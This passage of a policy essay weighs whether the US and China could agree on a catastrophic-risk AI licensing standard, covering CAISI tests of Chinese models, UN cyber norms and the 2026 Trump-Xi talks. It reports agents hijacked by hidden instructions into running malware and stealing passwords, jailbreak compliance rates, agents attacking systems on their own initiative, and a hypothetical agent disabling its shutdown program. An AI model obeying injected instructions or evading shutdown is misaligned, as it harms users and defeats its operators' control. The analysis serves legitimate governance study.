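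CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Three of the tests matter here:

- **Hijacking.** An attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to turn it away from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents ran malware and stole passwords. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 per cent of attempts, and the leading American model in none.
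- **Jailbreaking.** A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. With a common one, R1-0528 went along with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.
- **Party narratives.** CAISI asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many Communist Party narratives that CAISI judged inaccurate and misleading. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives V3.1's rates as 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models.

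The security gaps are large, but American models are vulnerable too. CAISI later reported on a large public test in which attackers hijacked every frontier model at least once. The political test depends more on the examiner than the security tests do. An American agency decided which statements about China were misleading, and some of its judgements on foreign relations were probably close to American policy.

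CAISI scored the three things separately, but the announcement discussed them together, warning that DeepSeek's security flaws and its censorship might both threaten American national security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the models "adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a similar reaction, that Chinese models are easier to subvert and more likely to push Party narratives. A Chinese official could fairly reply that Washington practises content security too. Some European agencies also do so. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for example, has tested DeepSeek for propaganda, according to CEPA.

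CAISI has tested at least four more Chinese models since then. In December 2025 it reported on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these figures are not comparable with the September ones.

The reports from 2026 contain no political scores. CAISI (2026) measured the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered hacking ability, hijacking and safeguards against misuse. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Kimi K3 that month, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dealt only with hacking.

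| Chinese models tested | Published | Hijacking or misuse | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Both | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | None reported | Yes, in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None reported | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Both | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Help with hacking | None reported |

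### The order on "woke AI"

Washington also sets political conditions for some American models. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

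The order defines neutrality partly by naming an ideology to avoid, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it calls "an existential threat to reliable AI". It counts the use of ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of that ideology. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. This is a real accuracy problem, but listing ideas that a model should not contain resembles what Chinese regulators do.

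The American and Chinese governments differ greatly in how much they can demand. A company that fails the American test loses a government customer and may have to pay for removing its model, but it can still sell to everyone else. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and a company can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions and specifications behind its model. In China, GB/T 45654 helps determine whether a chatbot can be offered to the public at all.

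The order also directs officials to make exceptions, where appropriate, for national security systems. American agencies may therefore set ideological neutrality aside when security is at stake. Chinese doctrine, by contrast, makes political security the foundation of national security.

### One institution, two tests

Supporters of a common standard can reply that one institution can run two separate tests. The CAC could keep its political question bank and 90 per cent pass mark for chatbots, and a different team could test frontier models for weapons and loss-of-control risks. A company's political score would not affect the result of the second test.

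CAISI's work suggests that this is feasible. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai did not have to reveal any filters or test banks. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to help build exploits in ten longer tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. CAISI learned this without reporting anything about Taiwan, although an earlier model from the same company had given Colville the official line on it. The 2026 reports give no reason for leaving out political questions, so CAISI may bring them back.

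The argument from shared tools fits this evidence poorly. In December 2025, CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, yet the model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests when CAISI used a jailbreak. The comparison is uneven, because CAISI used ordinary questions to measure censorship, but thorough political training clearly had not given the model strong protection against misuse. The censorship also does not always last. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model built from one of DeepSeek's that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, where the original had denied there was any evidence of camps.

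Safety and political control would still overlap in some inspections. A licence that required inspectors to examine a company's refusal training would expose the political part of that training, unless the company separated out the political data first. And if CrowdStrike is right, a tester looking for insecure code would have to mention Tibet and Falun Gong in the prompts, which Chinese officials might not allow. Neither problem would prevent a test of whether a model helps with weapons.

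The doctrinal argument is not much stronger. The holistic concept also covers food, yet an inspector can test grain for toxins without taking a view on socialist values. The second framework, as Jiang quotes it, justifies its concern about weapons by the risk that terrorists could undermine existing weapons controls and threaten peace in every region, not by the Party's survival. Doctrine is a better guide to priorities. If the CAC had too few staff for both tests, it would probably put political security first, as China's binding rules have so far.

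The institutional argument is the strongest, because testing safety separately from political content would not answer it. The same officials would still decide what to do with the results. The CAC could run an honest weapons test and then delay the licence for political reasons, or approve a favoured company whose model had failed. Other governments could guard against this by repeating the tests themselves, which is easy for open-weight models but requires the developer's help for closed ones.

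China could also give the catastrophic test to another agency. In 2025 Geopolitechs expected that a new international body, WAIO, would represent China and its allies abroad while the CAC kept its domestic system. That would give foreign governments a less political partner, but one with no power over Chinese developers. An agency running the test would need authority to refuse a licence without needing the CAC's approval.

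Chinese developers would have similar doubts about CAISI, which reports to the department whose secretary called their products "adversary AI". According to a NIST notice, CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI for federal buyers. The notice does not mention ideological neutrality, but those buyers must follow the order on "woke AI". If CAISI examined a Chinese company for a catastrophic-risk licence, the company would want assurance that its models' answers about Taiwan would not affect the result.

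## The case that rivalry is the obstacle, not definition

The United States and China could agree on which AI systems are dangerous and still refuse to license developers under a common standard. Each might fear that the standard would weaken its position in the AI race, that inspectors would learn how its models work, or that the other side would cheat. If these fears are the main obstacle, a better definition of safety will not produce an agreement.

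Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes close to this position. The September 2026 summit produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to VOA, McGuire said these results may already be near the most that present relations allow. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

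The small American lead over China in AI makes a common standard awkward for both sides. China would have a reason to refuse rules that slowed every developer equally, since they would keep the United States in front. If the rules applied only to the most capable models, they would for now fall mainly on American companies and help China catch up, which would give Washington a reason to refuse.

McGuire still thinks dialogue can help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of CSET has the similarly modest aim of getting the two countries to discuss how each sees the dangers and what it can do about them within its own system. Neither would have to accept the other's rules.

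American leaders say openly that they fear falling behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on much of its AI diplomacy with China, said America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*).

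When news of the planned AI talks came out in July, Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected tighter American controls to follow, according to Asia Times (2026). People who see an offer of talks as a move in the AI race will probably see a proposed safety standard the same way.

### How two governments can agree on a danger and still refuse

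Suppose both governments accept that a certain ability is dangerous, and each promises to stop training for six months whenever one of its models develops it. The invented numbers below show how one government might rank the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 0 (worst).

| | The other government keeps its promise | The other government breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 3 | 0 |
| Break the promise | 4 | 1 |

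Each government gets a better result by breaking the promise, whatever the other does. Both therefore break it and end up with 1, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here even though the two governments agree about the danger.

Now suppose a government fears its own secret project could escape control and hurt it as much as anyone. Winning the race by cheating is then worth less, say 2 instead of 4. The government now does better to keep its promise if the other government will keep its own (3 against 2), but it still does better to cheat if the other will cheat (1 against 0).

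The choice then depends on trust. Let *p* be the chance that the other government keeps its promise. A government that keeps its own promise gets 3*p* on average, and one that breaks it gets 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. With these numbers, keeping the promise is better when *p* is above one half, so a government need only think its rival is more likely than not to comply. Inspections could help persuade it.

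Rivalry is therefore a much greater obstacle for leaders who fear coming second more than they fear an uncontrollable system. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter suggests he is one of them. But the rivalry argument still depends partly on definition, because how seriously a leader takes loss of control is part of what that leader means by AI safety. Two governments can list the same danger and still weigh it very differently.

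### "Information security" at the United Nations

Russia, China and Western countries have had a similar dispute over computer networks since 1998, when Russia first brought a resolution on information security to the UN General Assembly. Western diplomats usually speak of "cybersecurity", which means protecting computers, networks and data. Russia and China prefer "information security", which can also cover what the information says and how it affects society. Both sides would call it a security problem if a foreign group hacked a television station. But if the group only posted videos calling for protests, most Western officials would call that speech, while Russian and Chinese officials might see a security threat.

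In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan submitted a draft International Code of Conduct for Information Security. States that accepted it would help curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". Western governments objected that the code would lend international support to censorship.

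The four countries, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised draft in January 2015. They removed the words about the spiritual and cultural environment and added that the rights people have offline also apply online, but they kept the pledge to curb information inciting separatism or extremism. They also added a promise not to use networks to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The UN adopted neither version.

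The dispute over definition probably decided this outcome. Western governments objected mainly to the clauses on content, and the revision removed only some of them. But the drafts also contained language against states that use their control of core technologies to undermine other countries' independence in this field. The United States had more of that control than any other country, so it would have had a reason to dislike the code even without the clauses on content.

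### Eleven norms that left content aside

In July 2015, six months after the second draft, 20 government experts at the UN agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The group included experts from the United States, Russia and China. They managed this largely by describing acts instead of settling what security means. For example:

- A state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law.
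- It should not knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyber operations.
- It should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents.
- It should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

The experts used the term "information and communications technologies", which both camps could accept. They even included a norm that states should respect human rights online, including freedom of expression. That December the General Assembly called on all member states to follow the report.

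Russia and China had proposed a code with content clauses in January, and in July their experts accepted a text without them. This is good evidence for a standard that covers only catastrophic risks, because neither definition nor rivalry prevented an agreement. But the norms were easy to accept, because they were voluntary and nobody had to admit inspectors or give up a weapon. A licence would be much harder to accept, since a government might have to stop one of its leading companies from training a model.

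States also complied poorly with the norms. On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over attacks on the Ukrainian grid, but Russia denied carrying them out. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept hidden access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. China also denied the accusation.

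Accusations also run the other way. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid, though President Trump denied it. Hidden access does not clearly break the norm against damaging infrastructure, because nothing has been damaged yet. Cutting the power does break it, at least if the attack also violates international law. The governments in these disputes all understood what a power grid was.

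The United States and China made a narrower promise in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Chinese intrusions declined around that time, but the American security company FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, before the promise. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with a campaign against technology companies, and American officials said China had broken its word. The two presidents had defined the forbidden act quite precisely but had not set up a neutral body to decide whether anyone had committed it.

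### The breakdown of 2017 and the consensus of 2021

The next group of UN experts, with 25 members, ended in June 2017 without an agreed report. The dispute was over international law, not political content. The United States wanted the report to confirm that the law of armed conflict, the right of self-defence and the law on countermeasures apply to cyber operations. (Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach.) Cuba's expert objected that this would treat malicious use of computers as equivalent to an armed attack and turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Russia and China reportedly refused to agree as well.

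The two sides disputed the definition of "armed attack", but their positions closely followed their interests. The United States was unusually good at identifying attackers and hitting back, so rules that recognised retaliation suited it, and its rivals had good reason to leave them out. Rivalry explains the breakdown better than the old argument over information security.

In 2018 the General Assembly set up two groups to continue the work. Russia proposed one, open to every member state, and the United States proposed the other, for 25 experts. Both groups reached consensus in 2021, although relations between the two countries had not improved. In April of that year, between the two agreements, the United States imposed sanctions on Russia, partly over the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders got into American government networks through a software update.

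The experts succeeded partly by reaffirming the 11 norms. They also wrote that the law of armed conflict applies only in armed conflicts, and that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict, which partly answered Cuba's complaint. Careful drafting made agreement possible even though the rivalry continued, but again nobody had to enforce what was agreed.

In May 2024 the UN opened a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a serious cyber incident. Governments could agree to the directory without deciding whether a hostile broadcast counts as a cyber incident. The directory resembles the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing now plan.

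### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the part of this record most relevant to licensing, because it is a binding treaty. Russia proposed the negotiations, and the General Assembly approved them in December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, over American and European opposition. Russia's 2021 draft included extremism and inciting subversion as crimes.

The final list of crimes was much narrower. It covers acts such as hacking, interfering with data, online fraud and the sexual exploitation of children, and leaves out the political offences Russia had proposed. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. Even the title is a compromise, with the Western term "Cybercrime" followed by a long phrase about crimes committed through "information and communications technology systems".

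Content returned to the treaty through its rules on sharing evidence. States may ask each other for electronic evidence about any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A government that punishes criticism of its leaders with five years in prison could therefore ask for evidence against a critic. The other state can refuse if it has good reason to think the case is about the person's political opinions, or if the act is not a crime under its own law. Human rights groups thought these protections were too weak.

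A licensing agreement could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the main text covered only CBRN weapons, cyber-attack and loss of control, but another article let regulators exchange information about any "serious AI incident" as each country defined it. A government could use that article to request information about a foreign chatbot that had insulted its leader. A catastrophic-only standard would have to limit its reporting and inspection clauses, as well as its tests, to catastrophic risk.

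China, Russia and the European Union signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not, although it had joined the consensus on the text ten months earlier, under a different president. Rivals can therefore agree on a narrow definition in a binding text and still fail to join the same treaty. The convention does not show whether they would let anyone examine their most valuable technology, because it deals with punishing criminals and commits governments mainly to police cooperation.

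### A dialogue with two names

The AI talks of 2026 began from a more concrete common interest. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

Neither government wants a criminal gang to have a model that can break into banks. But several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which a gang could download. A strict protocol would therefore burden those companies more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep their strongest models closed. The two governments could disagree over who should bear that burden even though they fear the same misuse.

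Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that discussing sensitive matters such as chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. But according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said in September that the first AI dialogue with the US had taken place within the eighth round of the countries' trade consultations, so the separation was incomplete from the start.

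The presidents then publicly differed over whether they shared a position on AI. Just before their summit in Washington on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, adding "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Later that day, Xi said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* interpreted as some openness to limits. Xi also told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026).

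They nevertheless agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". But Xinhua, China's state news agency, called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026), which also announced the incident channel and the continued dialogue, with the next round in November.

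Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, while Trump and his officials use it for AI in general. The difference did no harm here because nothing depended on the name, but in a licensing rule the definition would determine who needs a licence. If the rule covered only superintelligence in the researchers' sense, every developer could claim that its models were exempt. The maker of a simple customer-service chatbot might need a licence if the rule used Trump's sense.

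Paul Triolo told VOA that before the two governments can agree on when to notify each other through the incident channel, each will need rules at home requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. He thinks the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Rivalry could hinder the reporting of either. Reporting an accident may reveal what a government's laboratories can do, and reporting an attack may mean accusing the government that receives the report. In one case reported by VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, American officials would have had to explain that a private company's software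 had broken into it without orders from Washington.

Rivalry did not stop the two countries from doing detailed work on other subjects. That same month they agreed on recommendations for better tariff treatment of $30 billion of goods in each direction. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists fish, wood products and medical devices on one side, and toys and small appliances on the other. The two governments describe these goods as "non-sensitive", a description that does not fit frontier models.

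### Chip controls three days before the summit

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the American offer that came closest to licensing. The exchange might show officials how differently they test, but it would not require them to use the same tests or act on the results. Bessent also warned that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

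Six days later, on 16 November, his government tightened its controls on AI chips. American rules already restricted the sale of the most advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still train a model by renting time on them in a data centre in another country. The new measures aim to stop this. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

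Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, although Chinese companies had ordered few. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he justified the pressure partly on safety grounds, arguing that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber-attacks. In the same interview he said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. This is wrong, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models.

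Washington offered to share testing practices and cut off a source of computing power within the same week, which is strong evidence for the rivalry argument. A Chinese official could easily conclude that any common limit on training would become another way to hold China back. But the controls do not show that a standard is impossible, since the United States and the Soviet Union restricted trade in technology throughout the Cold War and still signed arms control treaties.

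### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China called for closer coordination to manage AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention chips. Washington had not yet published an account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. The clearest American version came from Trump, who told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, which credits Reuters.

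On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would have "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply. In September he had rejected guardrails altogether. The rivalry had not eased in the eight weeks between, so it cannot by itself explain how far he is willing to go. The report mentions one possible reason for the change, a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

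Bessent said on the same day that both presidents had agreed to something more specific: people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The evidence for this agreement is one-sided. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry wrote of human control in general and named no limits on military systems. The Czech report compares the pledge with the one Xi and Joe Biden made in November 2024, that people must decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

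The new pledge would cover more than nuclear weapons, so its terms matter more. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval were enough, a commander could start an operation in the morning and let the software choose targets until evening. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the pledge would work or how anyone would monitor it.

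Supporters of the rivalry argument can say that two presidents on friendly terms, who both acknowledge the danger, still produced nothing binding. But the 2026 talks never got far enough for definitions to cause trouble. Nobody had to decide which models needed a licence, or whether persuasion counted as a dangerous ability. Trump's explanation was that the two presidents had not discussed definitions. The talks are therefore much better evidence that rivalry slows negotiations than that definitions would be easy to settle once negotiations began.

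### Opposition to regulation at home

Some of what looks like rivalry may be ordinary resistance to regulation. Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that might destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Companies and investors would have that worry even if China had no AI industry. Trump could pursue strict rules at home without involving foreign inspectors, but he prefers voluntary commitments there too.

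California, New York and Illinois regulated frontier developers and China tests its chatbots, in each case without waiting for the other country to act. Fear of losing the race has therefore not stopped either country from regulating AI, although it may have kept the rules on catastrophic risk light.

Press accounts after Shenzhen described a conversation between the presidents but no separate session of the AI dialogue, which both governments had expected in November. According to Sky News Arabia, Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

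Britain will then take over the presidency of the G20, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree an international pact on AI by the Manchester summit in November 2027. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico report, says that he will need approval from both the United States and China, and that the American administration resists international regulation. If Burnham's officials draft a narrow list of dangers that neither power disputes, and either power still refuses to sign, there will be much better evidence than there is now that rivalry is the obstacle.

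## Whether both sides would measure the same danger and draw the same line

A narrow list of dangers, like one Burnham's officials might draft, would need at least five clauses. These would define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, what help with weapons a model must not give, what it must not do to computer networks, when it counts as out of control, and which models the rules cover. Chinese and Western texts already contain wording on all five.

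| Clause | Chinese texts | American and European texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Risks to "human survival and development", among others; no figure for AI | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage (California); no figure (EU) | Agreement on the idea, conflict over the number |
| CBRN misuse | Loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon (California) | Mostly agreement |
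| Cyber-attack | Spread of attack skills, weaker defences, attacks that agents start themselves | Attack without meaningful human oversight (California); cyber offence (EU) | Agreement on agents, conflict over states' own abilities |
| Loss of control | AI must always remain under human control | A model evades its developer or user (California) | Agreement on the behaviour, doubt about whose control |
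| Systems covered | Public services; applications graded by setting, capability and scale | Models above 10^26 operations (California) or 10^25 (EU) | Conflict |

The illustrative clauses that follow come from no government or treaty draft. They only show what a compromise might look like.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) looked for a Chinese equivalent of California's figures. The researchers, who work at universities in China, the United States and Britain, want China to build capability thresholds into its emergency planning. They define an AI catastrophe as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster, meaning at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. They consider this definition consistent with both SB 53 and the top tier of China's National Natural Disaster Relief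 Emergency Plan.

The Chinese and Californian thresholds match only loosely. The top level of the Chinese plan's 2024 version starts at 200 people dead or missing in one province, and the plan sets no threshold in money. A chemical release that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe in California but would reach only the second-lowest of the plan's four levels. The top category in China's rules on industrial accidents starts much lower, at 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan (about 14 million dollars) of direct losses. A Chinese negotiator could therefore defend a threshold of 30 or 200, depending on whether an AI catastrophe is more like a factory explosion or an earthquake.

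China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, epidemics and cyber-attacks. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. The list shows that officials must watch for AI incidents, but not how large an incident they expect. A separate TC260 guide for companies sorts incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, which it takes from an existing information security standard.

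The exact death threshold matters less in a licensing test than after an accident, when governments would have to decide whether a duty to report or shut down applied. A tester can find out whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent, but cannot predict whether the attack would kill 60 people or 250. The difference between a threshold of 50 and one of 200 is therefore fairly easy to settle, especially if each country may keep a lower figure at home.

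*Illustrative clause: a catastrophe is an event, or a chain of connected events, that kills at least 200 people or does at least 1 billion dollars of physical damage.*

A Chinese official might want the standard to cover serious harm to social stability as well. That would bring speech back into the standard, since a government can claim that a rumour has harmed stability without measuring the harm.

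### Weapons

TC260's second framework warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", in the translation that Zhang and colleagues quote. "Loss of control" here means that dangerous knowledge reaches people who should not have it, which can happen even when the AI system obeys every instruction. A translator who matched clauses by their key words could easily mistake this one for a warning about AI systems escaping human control.

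The lists of weapons differ slightly. The Chinese phrase includes missiles, which the term CBRN does not, and leaves out radiological weapons, such as a bomb that scatters radioactive material. The two differ more on how much help counts. California requires expert-level help and ignores information that is easy to find elsewhere. The Chinese phrase makes no such comparison. If a student asks how mustard gas harms the lungs and gets an encyclopaedia's answer, the California law would not treat that answer as a catastrophic risk, but an official could object to it under the Chinese wording.

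Chinese researchers have already written a clause closer to the American one. The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets a red line against models that lower the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. "Lowering barriers" implies a comparison with what people could do before. To measure this, the framework recommends two American question sets, WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge useful for biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which tests the practical knowledge of a laboratory biologist. Evaluators in the two countries could therefore start from the same questions. However, both sets are multiple-choice, so a model that scores well has shown extensive knowledge but may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of failed experiments.

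Chinese diplomats may start from a narrower position than the researchers. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, China's official white paper on arms control flags the combination of AI and chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses, but does not address AI's other chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks or its use in cyber-attacks.

*Illustrative clause: with its refusals removed, a model must not give a person without specialist training substantially more help than existing sources in making or spreading a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon capable of causing a catastrophe.*

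Each government would have to run the nuclear part of the tests on its own to protect its secrets. But neither would have to give up anything it admits to wanting, since China and the United States have both joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and neither wants outsiders to have nuclear weapons.

### Hacking

No treaty bans hacking tools, and intelligence agencies use them routinely. A government that accepted a limit on its models' hacking ability could not easily check whether its rival had done the same. A stockpile of software flaws is also useful only while it stays secret, so neither side could show the other its tests without ruining some of its own weapons.

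Hacking skills help defenders too, since a model that can break into a power company can also find the weak point before an attacker does. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A rule that weakened every model's hacking skills would have hurt the victim's investigation.

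Existing texts mostly don't cover the state's own hacking. SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for defence or national security. The World Internet Conference report calls military AI an important part of safety governance but excludes it from the study.

Yet each government worries about the other's models. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. If he is right, China has as much reason to want a similar model as to want limits on the American ones.

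TC260's third framework splits the danger into three parts. The first two are that AI lets people launch complex attacks by giving orders in ordinary language, and that defences fall behind. On the second, the framework adds that uneven AI development upsets the balance of cybersecurity abilities. That complaint is about who has the best models, so no test of a single model can settle it. In Washington, Bessent calls America's lead, which is the same imbalance, the country's best defence.

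The third part is much easier for both sides to share. An agent pursuing a legitimate task may break the rules and attack on its own initiative, without warning. California's phrase about cyber-attacks without meaningful human oversight covers nearly the same thing. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, also singled out models that leave their test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India.

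*Illustrative clause: a developer must prevent its models from attacking any computer system without the owner's permission, and must restrict access to a model that can break into well-protected critical systems without human help.*

This wording limits what developers let loose but doesn't cover models that governments keep. Both states might sign it for that reason, but the omission is a serious gap because a model held by an intelligence agency can also escape. The second half of the wording would again burden developers of open-weight models the most.

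### Whose control

The third framework calls for AI to always remain "under human control". This could mean control by the operator, the public or the state, and an AI could be under the control of one but not the others.

- A dissident runs an open-weight model at home and uses it to write leaflets. The operator is in control and the state is not.
- A police force uses an agent to choose people for questioning. It obeys the officers, but residents cannot find out how it chooses or object. The operator and the state are in control and the public is not.
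- An agent at a power company disables its own shutdown program and keeps working. Nobody is in control.

In SB 53, control means control by the operator, since the law refers to a model that evades its developer or user. Chinese drafters usually mean the same when they describe particular behaviour. For instance, the third framework's list of misbehaviour includes refusing a user's instructions, and the Chinese policy on agents of May 2026 leaves the final decision with users.

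Chinese writers cite the state's interests when they explain why control matters. Wang Yingchun's commentary, reported by China Daily, ties control to national security and social stability as well as human survival. OhmyNews adds that the third framework's appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty. An official who interprets "human control" in light of those aims could treat the model that obeys the dissident as a failure of control. American law protects the public little better in the second example, because the police agent does not evade the people who operate it.

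*Illustrative clause: a model is out of control when it goes beyond what its operator has authorised and the operator cannot promptly stop it.*

Excluding thieves in a separate clause is safer than writing "lawful operator". The dissident may be breaking Chinese law on content, and under that wording would no longer count as the operator.

Western researchers have not agreed on what the term means either. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reviewed definitions from AI and from older fields such as aviation and nuclear power, then proposed three grades of its own, ranked by how severe the event is and how long it lasts: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. OpenAI's practice has also changed. Its Preparedness Framework has no threshold for resisting shutdown, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control and for the other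 three dangers in the EU's code.

The two countries may still disagree about how much attention the danger deserves. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a large state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely soon. A rule that requires certain safeguards only if a model has a certain ability would partly avoid this dispute. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to Holden Karnofsky, who called it an "if-then commitment". Someone who thinks the ability is decades away can accept the rule, since the safeguards should not be required until then. But that person would still have to pay for the tests, and may think the money would be better spent on preventing fraud.

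### Which models

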